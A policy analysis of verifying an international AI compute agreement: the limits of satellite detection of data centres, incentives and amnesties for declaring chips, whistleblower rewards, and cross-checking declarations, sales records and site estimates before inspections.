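Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their main reason is that cooling towers and large water-cooled plants are worth buying only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a smaller data centre normally uses the same cooling equipment as a hospital. The number of similar buildings also rises quickly below about that size.

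There is much less direct evidence. It comes from Clymer's classifier, whose sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results can't show where in that range the break falls. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

Cooling equipment also doesn't change with size as neatly as the economic argument implies. Stargate Abilene uses air-cooled chillers even though each of its buildings draws more than 100 MW, so it is identifiable by the number of chillers rather than the type. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, which makes some sites well above 10 MW hard to identify. The 10 MW figure is best treated as the middle of a wide range of sizes over which finding a site goes from unlikely to likely.

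A 10 MW cutoff could correspond to anything from about 4,800 H100e, at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, to about 22,000, at the efficiency of Google's Fort Wayne site. The computing capacity that fits below the cutoff is also growing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a 10 MW site built two years from now could have roughly 2.5 times the capacity of one built today.

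### Tracking chips or finding sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates satellite and aerial surveillance in an appendix as very useful for finding clusters of 100,000 and 10,000 H100e. At 1,000 H100e, the appendix rates it somewhat useful but not reliable. It gives surveillance no role at 100 H100e, which is still above the agreement's threshold of 16.

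The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than a test, and one of the reasons given for them is doubtful. Scher and colleagues write that sites above 10,000 H100e usually have a substantial footprint, but 10,000 H100s can fit in a building the size of a supermarket. At the lower end of the range, an analyst would have to rely on the substation and the cooling equipment.

Scher and Thiergart argued a year earlier for tracking chips instead, mainly because of distributed training, in which several data centres train one AI model together. A project that needed 100,000 H100s could split them across 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide a site that size. Even if splitting up the work raised its cost by 30%, a determined government could afford it.

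They add that over 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors working from a list of data centres would waste many visits and might ask to enter sensitive government buildings. The supply chain for chips, by contrast, is narrow, they say, with fewer than 20 factories able to make them.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both works, and a 6 MW site is below the size at which the later one rates imagery as very useful. The draft agreement also relies heavily on tracking chips, and it rates supply-chain records as very useful for checking on other countries, down to 16 H100e. Its timetable calls for monitoring to begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, with the rest taking up to two years. Satellites help mainly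 with the first of these deadlines. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments monitor both chips and data centre construction.

The size of the smallest site a verifier needs to worry about is still disputed, and depends partly on whether distributed training works well at large scale. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that training across several campuses was still uncommon, though developers had demonstrated it at a scale below that of the largest models.

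Even without distributed training, imagery can't find every cluster that could break a strict limit. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. According to its table, 10,000 H100e would reach that limit in a little over a day and 1,000 H100e in about 12 days. The smaller cluster could fit in a 1 MW site that looks like a hotel from above.

The sites of concern are also likely to get smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Combined with the improvement in performance per watt, this would cut the power needed by a factor of almost five each year. If both trends continued, a project that needs 100 MW today would need about 21 MW next year and about 4 MW the year after. A verifier concerned only with the most advanced models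 would have more time, because developers keep using more computing power for those.

Splitting a project over many sites makes each site harder to find but gives the verifier more chances to find one, a drawback for the owner that Scher and Thiergart don't discuss. If the verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance per site, that falls to 33%. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because an analyst who missed one site would probably miss others built to the same design. Finding one site would reveal only a twentieth of the chips, although its suppliers and network connections might lead investigators to the other sites.

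Scher and colleagues also propose collecting several years of past sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors, which would identify many first buyers. Those records would be little help in tracing a chip that had been resold twice. Looking for the building that houses the chip might work better, but only if enough other chips were there too.

### Chips in storage

AI chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat, so they need no chillers, generators or substation. A warehouse full of them looks like any other warehouse. The warehouse can also be small, because boxed chips take up less room than chips in a working data centre, which needs space for aisles and cooling.

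Large stocks of uninstalled chips are normal. Chipmakers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, an average of 2.5 million a quarter. If chips take three months to go into service, as Epoch AI assumes, around 2.5 million H100e were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation at any time that year. That is more than twice the million that may be unaccounted for. A search for data centres would also miss the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

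The sites a verifier finds should therefore have the total capacity for fewer chips than were sold, even if the search misses nothing, and a verifier that ignored this would search for data centres that don't exist.

How much stored chips matter depends on the verifier's purpose. Smuggled chips have already broken export controls, even if nobody has plugged them in. Stored chips can't breach a limit on AI training until somebody installs them, and 10,000 chips need a building with 10 MW of power and cooling. If the owner has to construct that building, free satellite images may show the work months before the chips start running, in which case storage only delays detection. But the owner could also put the chips in an existing data centre.

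### Chips added to a declared site

If an owner declares a data centre but understates the number of chips inside, an imagery search has no new site to find. The building is already on the verifier's list, and the verifier expects it to give off heat.

Adding chips to a site may not change its exterior. An extra 10,000 H100s would need about 14.5 MW of IT power at their maximum rating, which would fall within the margin of error of an estimate for a 100 MW site. Electricity records might not reveal the added chips either. Large sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so an owner could add a substantial load without exceeding the site's rating.

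Some sites appear to have room for many undeclared chips. At the Google building in Omaha, the cooling towers could support more IT power than Epoch AI lists, and the difference would be enough for about 77,000 H100s. Nothing suggests that Google has undeclared chips there, but the images could not rule it out.

Conventional data centres raise the same problem, since they already have power and cooling and far outnumber AI sites. An image can reveal an expansion that needs new chillers or a larger substation. For anything smaller, the verifier has to compare purchase records with the declaration or count the chips inside.

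### When the owner is hiding the site

The detectable sizes above assume a normal data centre that the owner hasn't tried to disguise. For such sites, Koopmanschap and Barten rate both satellite and aerial images as effective down to 10,000 H100e. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they judge both kinds of image, as well as electricity monitoring, to be partly effective at 100,000 H100e and ineffective at 10,000 and below.

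Hiding therefore makes the smallest reliably detectable site at least ten times larger. They think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, since it needs roughly as much power as a small city, but they don't think a verifier could completely rule out a hidden site of that size. Hiding makes less difference at 1,000 H100e, because a satellite search would probably miss the site even if nobody hid it.

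These ratings are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not investigate concealment in depth and that its effects are very uncertain. Nobody has published a trial in which one team hid a data centre and another tried to find it, so there is no measured detection rate for data centres of any size. Teague and colleagues concluded that underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, though the risk is not zero.

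This uncertainty greatly affects what a verifier can conclude from a search that finds nothing. Suppose a verifier believes there is a 20% chance that a country has an undeclared site of 10,000 H100e, then searches the whole country without finding one. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a site, the probability that one exists falls to about 2%, but it falls only to about 15% if hiding had cut the chance of detection to 30%.

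The verifier would see the same empty result in both cases and could not tell from the images which detection rate applied. It would need other evidence to lower the probability further, such as sales records that accounted for nearly all the country's chips or a lack of reports from the people who would have built and run the site. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence for small sites, which employ fewer people.

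## Giving owners reasons to declare

Owners already know how many chips they hold and where, which is what a verifier is trying to find out. Each owner that declares this information to the verifier also raises the risk for those that stay silent.

Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could be AI data centres, and the verifier has the resources to properly investigate 200 of them. An owner hiding chips in one of the buildings faces a 20% chance of being investigated. If the owners of 600 other buildings declare, the verifier can use the same resources to investigate half of the remaining 400, and that owner's risk rises to 50%. Some declarations will be false, so the verifier can't ignore the 600 declared buildings, but checking them takes less effort than searching for unknown sites.

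The same feedback can keep declarations low. If owners think the verifier is unlikely to find their chips, few will declare them, and the search will remain too large to pose a credible threat. A search therefore needs to make detection a credible threat early.

### The owner's choice

A simple model shows how high the chance of detection has to be. It uses four quantities:

- V is what the chips are worth to the owner if they stay hidden.
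- D is what they are worth once declared.
- F is the penalty for an owner caught hiding them.
- p is the chance of detection.

The model assumes that an owner who is caught loses the chips and also pays the penalty. Hiding is then worth (1 − p) × V − p × F on average. Declaring is worth D for certain. Declaring is the better choice when:

p > (V − D) ÷ (V + F)

For example, a company whose chips are worth $300 million hidden and $240 million declared, and which faces a $300 million penalty, has a threshold of 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. A state-backed owner's chips might also be worth $240 million declared but $1,000 million hidden, because they run a military programme that can't get chips elsewhere. No court can fine this owner, so the penalty is zero and the threshold is 760 ÷ 1,000, or 76%.

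These figures are invented, but the gap between the two owners is realistic. Imagery could plausibly create a 10% risk for a company with an ordinary 10 MW site. Nobody has demonstrated a 76% chance of finding a site of that size when the owner is disguising it.

The p in the formula is the owner's estimate of the detection rate, which may be far from the true rate. A verifier can raise that estimate by publicising the sites it finds, and can lower it by publishing a detailed account of what its methods miss.

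The model treats detection as a single event, but a verifier can search every year. A 5% annual chance of detection adds up to about 14% over three years, which would be enough to change the company's decision. But an owner caught in the third year has already used the chips for two years, and the chips lose value as newer ones come out.

The decision to declare also depends on the owner's attitude to risk. A cautious company might declare at a 5% chance of detection to avoid a loss that would bankrupt it, while an executive who expects to leave before the chips are found might still hide them at 20%. Owners can also declare some of their chips and hide the rest, perhaps in the same building, which the model doesn't account for.

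### Changing the terms

The next table shows how different policies would move the two thresholds. Each row changes one thing from the starting case.

| Change | Term affected | Company's threshold | State-backed owner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 10% | 76% |
| Declared owners receive $30 million in compensation or support | D rises | 5% | 73% |
| Hidden chips lose $30 million in value because makers won't support them | V falls | 5% | 75% |
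| The penalty rises by $300 million, and the owner has to pay it | F rises | 7% | 58% |
| There is no amnesty, so declaring costs $100 million in fines | D falls | 27% | 86% |
| A caught owner keeps the chips at their declared value | Loss if caught falls | 17% | 100% |

Confiscation matters most for the state-backed owner. If the verifier can neither confiscate the chips nor fine the owner, this owner has no reason to declare even if detection is certain, because being caught leaves it no worse off than declaring.

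**Amnesty for past purchases.** Without an amnesty, a company that bought smuggled chips would be confessing to an offence by declaring them. The amnesty has to bind every authority that could punish the owner, including customs and tax officials. Owners who don't trust it will put a lower value on D, even if it is legally binding.

**Continued lawful use.** Most of a declared chip's value comes from the owner's ability to keep running it. A regime that only records ownership would leave D close to V for an ordinary cloud company. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would burden owners more, because they would have to move their chips into monitored facilities where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. Strict monitoring makes declared chips safer from the verifier's point of view, but it also gives owners more reason to hide chips instead of declaring them.

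**Compensation.** A verifier could pay owners for declaring, or buy the chips outright. Buying a million H100e would cost $18 billion at $18,000 each, the price implied by the Supermicro case. Paying above the market rate would also encourage people to acquire chips just to sell them to the verifier.

Chipmakers could refuse repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, and second-hand buyers could refuse to buy them. This would have less effect in China, which already has a market for chips without official support.

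Export controls complicate all of these policies. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips has little to fear from its own government, which hasn't banned their sale. The United States has few ways to fine the company or take the chips, so a US amnesty would offer it almost nothing. Declarations are more promising under an international agreement, because each owner would answer to its own government. To persuade reluctant governments, Scher and colleagues suggest offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if those fail.

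### Paying people to report hidden chips

Whistleblower rewards raise p without changing the threshold. They are most useful where imagery is weakest, because employees know about sites too small to find from above.

A site is much more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 50 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten people, it is under 10%. In practice the chances aren't independent, since an owner who screens staff for loyalty reduces all of them at once.

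The main US proposal is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Rounds, says that an informant whose original information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, would set up a secure reporting platform, and fines would fund the rewards. The bill also promises informants confidentiality and protection from retaliation. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version, says that foreigners would be eligible and that only fines above $1 million would qualify for rewards.

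These rewards could be large. Several smuggling cases reported in 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each, according to Lawfare, a legal and national security site. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so an informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million from the maximum fine on a $100 million shipment.

The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. According to *Issue Brief*, from the American think tank IAPS, that programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Its record is encouraging for cases against companies with assets in the United States. But an engineer who reports a state-backed site in China might earn nothing, because the reward is a share of a fine that nobody can collect. A treaty body that wanted such reports would have to pay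 informants from its own budget and help them leave the country.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved its version of the bill 43 to 1 in April, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) lists three chip bills in the annual defence bill, and this bill is not one of them.

### Who would have to register

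Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, is far too low to enforce with imagery. Nearly all the pressure to register would therefore have to come from sales records, informants and inspections.

Under the original rule, an evader could also avoid registering by splitting thousands of chips into clusters below the limit and training a model across them. The agreement already banned such training, but an evader caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. In April 2026, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) team that drafted the agreement, announced a second limit. Clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register.

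The memory limit makes the biggest difference for chips that have a lot of memory but little computing power. Nvidia's original H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and about 0.15 H100e of computing power. Under the old rule, an owner could have kept about 107 of them in an unregistered cluster, but the new limit allows only 13.

MIRI calculates that the change would make secretly training an advanced model cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many clusters. The operation would need tens of thousands of clusters, each visited by technicians, so many more people could report it. These results come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and MIRI had not yet released the full report when it announced the change.

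A register of chip owners would need to follow each chip through later sales. Having both the seller and the buyer confirm each transfer would stop sellers from claiming to have passed chips to someone who never received them. A refundable deposit could give owners a reason to keep the entries current. For example, the maker might pay 5% of a chip's price into a fund, which would return the money to the registered owner in five yearly instalments. The owner of a $30,000 chip would receive $300 a year. That is too little to tempt a determined smuggler, but an unclaimed instalment would alert the verifier to a chip that had changed hands. The scheme would not cover chips sold before it began.

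### Location checks by law and by contract

The Chip Security Act's location rules were still before Congress in December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill text released on 8 December would newly require businesses to track their chips. The House could vote that week, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

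Earlier drafts allowed several methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from US-headquartered companies that control the chips, and "ping" checks, in which a server at a known location signals the chip and the reply time shows the maximum distance between them. A certificate is a kind of declaration, so some owners could have complied with that draft without independent measurement. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version made audits one option among several and described them only as periodic, which could give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

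Nvidia has begun to ask for something similar through its contracts. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company gave no start date and that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building.

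The requirement works mainly by raising D. Citing Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported earlier in November that cloud companies in the region had to join the system to become official Nvidia partners. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped it get approved for GPUs.

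The model predicts this response from a company that wants to keep buying. A company that gets its chips from smugglers has no such relationship to protect. The tool's coverage is also small so far. Nvidia says it monitors over 100,000 GPUs, while the company had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025.

### What happened with offshore bank accounts

No government has run an amnesty for AI chips, but the United States has run one for secret foreign bank accounts. Like chips, these accounts are valuable, easy to hide and hard to find from outside. In 2007 Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at the Swiss bank UBS, began telling US authorities how the bank helped American clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in February 2009 to settle criminal charges, and in August it agreed to a process for handing over details of about 4,450 accounts.

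The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened a disclosure programme between those two events. Account holders who came forward paid their back taxes and a penalty of 20% of their highest balance, and generally avoided prosecution. Those who did not risked prison and a penalty of up to 50% of the balance for each year they wilfully failed to report. Leaving aside prison and the back taxes, which were owed either way, someone facing a single 50% penalty would gain by declaring if the chance of detection were above 40%. If two years of penalties took the whole balance, the threshold would be 20%.

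About 15,000 people came forward before the deadline in October 2009, more than three times the number of accounts in the UBS agreement. The agreement covered less than a tenth of the 52,000 UBS accounts that the IRS had asked about, but the two governments kept the selection criteria secret until after the deadline. Clients had to decide without knowing whether their names were on the list, which probably made a modest risk of detection seem much higher.

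The IRS reopened the programme in 2011 and 2012. When it announced the closure in 2018, it reported that more than 56,000 people had taken part since 2009 and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Participation peaked at about 18,000 people in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017. The IRS attributed the decline partly to foreign banks reporting more accounts directly.

The Government Accountability Office (2013), in *Offshore Tax Evasion*, examined more than 10,000 closed cases from the 2009 programme and found a median balance of $570,000. Only 6% of cases had penalties above $1 million, but they brought in almost half of the penalty money. A chip amnesty might follow the same pattern, with many small owners coming forward but a few large ones holding most of the capacity, so a verifier should measure success by the capacity declared, in H100e, rather than by the number of declarations.

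Many people also declared without using the amnesty. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues, 2020) estimates from tax records that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most began reporting their accounts without ever admitting that they had broken the rules. A verifier whose main aim is to locate chips should therefore consider accepting a declaration without asking for a confession.

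The precedent gives reason to hope that companies and individuals who fear prosecution will declare, but the threat in that case came from an informant and a bank's client list, and satellite images don't identify anyone. The closest equivalent for chips would be the sales ledger of a large reseller. The verifier could frighten hundreds of buyers at once by announcing that it had the ledger without saying who was in it. The precedent offers little guidance on state-backed owners, who don't face prison.

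Birkenfeld's case shows that informants may need legal protection as well as a reward. He went to prison for his part in the scheme because prosecutors said he had concealed his dealings with his biggest client. In 2012 the IRS paid him a $104 million reward. People who could report a hidden data centre will often have helped to build or run it, so they may want immunity before they ask about money.

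### When owners expect an amnesty

An amnesty can encourage smuggling if companies expect it, because they can buy smuggled chips now, use them in secret and declare them later. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, because negotiations could last for years and companies would know that an amnesty was under discussion.

In the model, an expected amnesty can make buying smuggled chips profitable. Suppose the company in the first example could buy its chips from a smuggler for $220 million, and the chance of detection is 20%. Hiding them is worth 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 300, or $180 million, so the purchase would lose $40 million. But if the company expects an amnesty that will make the chips worth $240 million, it gains $20 million by buying them.

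A less generous amnesty would fix this. D has to be above $180 million to persuade owners who already have hidden chips to declare them, and below $220 million to avoid making new purchases profitable. This range narrows as the chance of detection falls. At a 10% chance, hiding the chips is worth $240 million, so buying them is profitable even without an amnesty, and no value of D meets both conditions. In this example, the chance of detection has to exceed about 13% for an amnesty to work without encouraging more smuggling.

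The usual remedy is a cut-off date, with the amnesty covering only chips bought before the verifier announced it. Owners may lie about when they bought their chips, but the maker's shipping records, matched to serial numbers, show the earliest possible date. Those records can't show when later sales took place, so someone could still buy an old chip from a smuggler after the cut-off and backdate the sale.

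The verifier can also offer worse terms to owners who declare late. The IRS raised its standard penalty from 20% of the balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. Someone who guessed in 2009 that the programme would reopen therefore paid only five percentage points more for waiting two years. In 2014, the IRS raised the penalty to 50% for clients of banks that the government had publicly identified as under investigation. For chips, the verifier could offer worse terms to a reseller's customers once investigators had named the reseller.

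Evidence on whether amnesties damage compliance in the long run is mixed. *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run* (Alm and Beck, 1993) found that a 1985 amnesty in Colorado had no lasting effect on the level or trend of tax collections. But that was a single amnesty, and people who have seen several may be more inclined to wait for the next. Waiting is a greater risk with chips than with bank accounts because an owner who waits two years may already have trained the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

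## Comparing declarations, records and site estimates, and deciding where to inspect

Once owners have declared their chips, a verifier has three accounts of them. Sales records show who bought the chips, declarations show who holds them and where, and site estimates show roughly how many each building could run.

The verifier can compare national totals from declarations, records and site estimates, even where it can't match owners to sites. At smaller scales, it checks records and site estimates against declarations separately. Invoices rarely show which building the chips went to, so the verifier checks invoices against each owner's declared total. Images don't show who owns the chips, so it checks site estimates against what owners declared at each address.

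Suppose a cloud company has invoices for 50,000 H100s and declares 40,000 at one site and 10,000 at another, so its total matches the records. At about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100, the two sites should need 58 MW and 14.5 MW. If image estimates put them at 60 MW and 40 MW, the smaller site could power about 17,500 more H100s than the company declared. Checking the declaration against the invoices would miss any smuggled chips there, because they would not be on the invoices.

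### What a mismatch can mean

| Mismatch | Suspicious explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Running site with no declaration | Hidden AI chips | Ordinary cloud servers or a bitcoin mine |
| More cooling than the declared chips need | Undeclared chips in a declared building | Spare chillers, ordinary servers or halls awaiting equipment |
| Less cooling than the declared chips need | The owner has secretly sold or moved chips | Chips in storage, more efficient chips than the analyst assumed, or cooling that images don't show |
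| Declared chips with no recorded sale | Smuggling | A second-hand purchase, a sale before records began, or an invoice in a server maker's name |
| Recorded sale with no declaration | Hidden or resold chips | Chips in transit |

The delay between buying chips and running them can by itself create a large gap between records and site estimates. If an owner's fleet doubles every year and chips take three months to go into service, about 16% of the chips it has bought will not be running yet. The verifier can allow for this by comparing today's site estimates with total purchases as of three months ago. An owner hiding chips could claim they are awaiting installation, but an inspector can ask to see the boxed chips.

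Declared chips with no recorded sale are partly good news, since an amnesty is meant to get owners to declare them. The verifier should be able to use their serial numbers to find the maker's invoice and the first buyer, and then has to subtract the chips from that buyer's total to avoid counting them twice.

At the country level, this mismatch can be used to test estimates of smuggling. Suppose Chinese owners declared Nvidia chips totaling 1 million H100e. They bought about 400,000 H100e through official channels, so about 600,000 would have come some other way. That is close to Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000, but the upper end of the estimate is 1.6 million, so another million could still be undeclared.

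### How much one site can hide

Suppose an owner declares chips that need 100 MW of IT power, and the image estimate is also 100 MW. The match doesn't rule out undeclared chips, because Epoch AI's 80% margin of error is a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of 71 to 140 MW. If the true value were 140 MW, the site would have 40 MW of undeclared equipment, enough for about 27,500 H100s on top of the 68,800 declared. At the rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten use, it would be enough for 40,000.

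A declared site can therefore conceal a cluster well above the 10,000 H100e that satellites can usually find in a building of its own.

The same margin of error makes it hard to decide when a mismatch is worth pursuing. If the verifier questions every owner whose site estimate is more than 1.4 times its declaration, it will question about ten out of 100 honest owners. It will also miss half of the owners who have 40% more chips than they declared. Raising the cutoff to 1.84 reduces the false alarms to about one in 100, but then the verifier catches only about 15% of those cheaters. (These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, so overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely.)

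Even a large mismatch is weak evidence. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an owner has 40% more chips than it declared, and a 95% chance that the declaration is accurate. If the owner declared 100 MW and the verifier estimates 140 MW, the chance of undeclared chips rises only to about 11%. That is enough to justify writing to the owner for an explanation, but not accusing it.

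### Adding up a hundred sites

An estimated total for many sites can be much more accurate than the estimate for each site. If each estimate is within a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence, its standard deviation is about 26%. For 100 equal sites with independent errors, overestimates mostly cancel underestimates, and the total's uncertainty is about a tenth of that, or 3%. If all 100 estimates have the same error, the total's uncertainty stays at 26%.

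Most real cases are in between. If *s* is the share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that all sites have in common, and *n* is the number of sites, then:

uncertainty in the total = uncertainty per site × √(s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

The next table applies this to 100 sites of 100 MW each, which together could run about 6.9 million H100s.

| Share of variance in common | Uncertainty in the total (one standard deviation) | Equivalent in H100s |
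|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 180,000 |
| One tenth | 9% | 600,000 |
| One quarter | 13% | 920,000 |
| All | 26% | 1.8 million |

A small error shared across site estimates matters more than many independent errors. If a tenth of the variance is shared, estimating 1,000 sites instead of 100 would reduce the uncertainty only from 9% to 8%. If a quarter is shared, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the million H100e that may be unaccounted for worldwide.

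Several errors in Epoch AI's method are likely to be shared across sites. If its cooling model overestimates the capacity of a common type of chiller, it will overestimate the capacity of every site that uses one. Epoch AI also applies the same IT overhead to every kind of chip, and a wrong guess about which chips a company has been buying affects the estimates for all of that company's sites.

Other errors are shared by sites with the same owner or design. A chiller's real capacity depends on the temperatures at which the operator runs it, and a company probably chooses similar temperatures at all its data centres. An analyst who mistakes one site's condensers for cooling towers will probably repeat the mistake wherever the company uses the same equipment. Miscounting fans in a blurred image is closer to an independent error.

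Inspections can measure the error that the site estimates have in common. If inspectors recorded the actual IT power at 25 randomly chosen sites, the verifier could compare it with the estimates and learn the average error to within about 5%. The verifier could then correct the estimates for unvisited sites. The correction would be less reliable for hidden sites, whose owners may have chosen unusual cooling to avoid notice.

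Comparing estimates with declarations is a cheaper way to check the model, provided most owners are honest. If estimates are 20% above declarations almost everywhere, the model probably overestimates. If they match for most owners but are 40% above declarations at all ten of one company's sites, that company either has a lot of spare cooling capacity or is hiding chips.

### Checking Horinger against Huawei's chip sales

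Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, published on 6 November 2026, is the closest public example of such a comparison. Huawei had made no declaration, so the researchers could only compare satellite images of the site with estimates of how many chips Huawei had sold.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the North zone because it had far fewer cooling towers, which suggested it housed ordinary servers. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, and the cooling model estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW.

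Optical images showed that some of the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed trails of colour around several fans. A spinning fan leaves these trails because a satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments. The fourth building showed no such signs. A local government announcement implied that it was complete in September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

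Epoch AI's directory lists only 170 MW as operational because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes that about 76% of the racks in the other three are in use. That rate was reported for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, so it may be wrong for Huawei's buildings. If the three running buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of the listed 81,000.

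Horinger therefore has 116 MW more cooling capacity than it needs for the chips Epoch AI thinks are running there. That would be enough to cool about 80,000 H100s, although a delayed building and some empty racks explain the surplus without hidden chips.

Cottier and Bye estimated which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They then compared this with supply. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the three buildings running by August would have used about 11% of them, a share Cottier and Bye considered plausible.

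The check is weak because it would have passed for any value in the interval. At 0.76 H100e per 910C, the interval corresponds to 5% to 20% of the chips sold. The two accounts also aren't independent, since the researchers used the sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings. Epoch AI produces the sales figures by combining outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's output, rather than by using factory records.

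Comparing site estimates with chip supply becomes a stricter test as analysts add sites. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus at Bayin Ulanqab has 108,000 H100e of 910Cs, or about 142,000 chips. Together, the two campuses would account for 27% of the 910Cs sold by March. About seven campuses of this size would account for all of them. If analysts found many more than seven, either the sales estimate would be too low or some halls would contain other chips, such as smuggled Nvidia hardware.

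The study found no mismatch, so there was nothing for an inspector to follow up. Its main conclusion was that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. After a broad search of China's data centre hubs, the researchers thought only Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu site were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Total data centre power is too imprecise a measure to reveal unrecorded chips in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of Chinese data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own total, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts. Even if all 660,000 H100e in the median smuggling estimate were H100s, they would need only about 1 gigawatt, or 4% of that total.

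### From a question to an inspection

The easiest way to resolve a mismatch is to ask the owner about it. If the site appears to have more cooling than its declared chips need, the owner can supply the chiller model and its design temperatures. The analyst can then use the real cooling capacity instead of an estimate based on fan sizes. Electricity bills can show how much of that capacity the site uses. An owner who claims to have ordinary servers can provide the purchase records.

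Documents can be false, so the verifier may also need to check the chips themselves. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how BIS, the US export control agency, or accredited auditors could do this for exported chips. They recommend using cheaper remote methods first and reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and unexplained anomalies.

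Before a visit, the company sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. BIS would need the inventory because its existing records show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, but not how many are at a site today.

An inspector can check for missing chips by picking serial numbers at random from the declaration and asking to see those chips. If 10% are missing, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This method can't reveal undeclared chips, so the inspector also has to pick chips in the building and look them up in the declaration. In the earlier example, with 27,500 undeclared H100s and 68,800 declared ones, ten chips picked at random would include an undeclared one about 97% of the time. This works only if the inspector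 can enter every hall, because an owner would keep the undeclared chips behind a locked door.

Serial numbers can also be forged. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, complete with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to verify the identities of the people they meet, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and use its built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity.

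During a video walkthrough, the auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. A video walkthrough is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as less effective than going in person.

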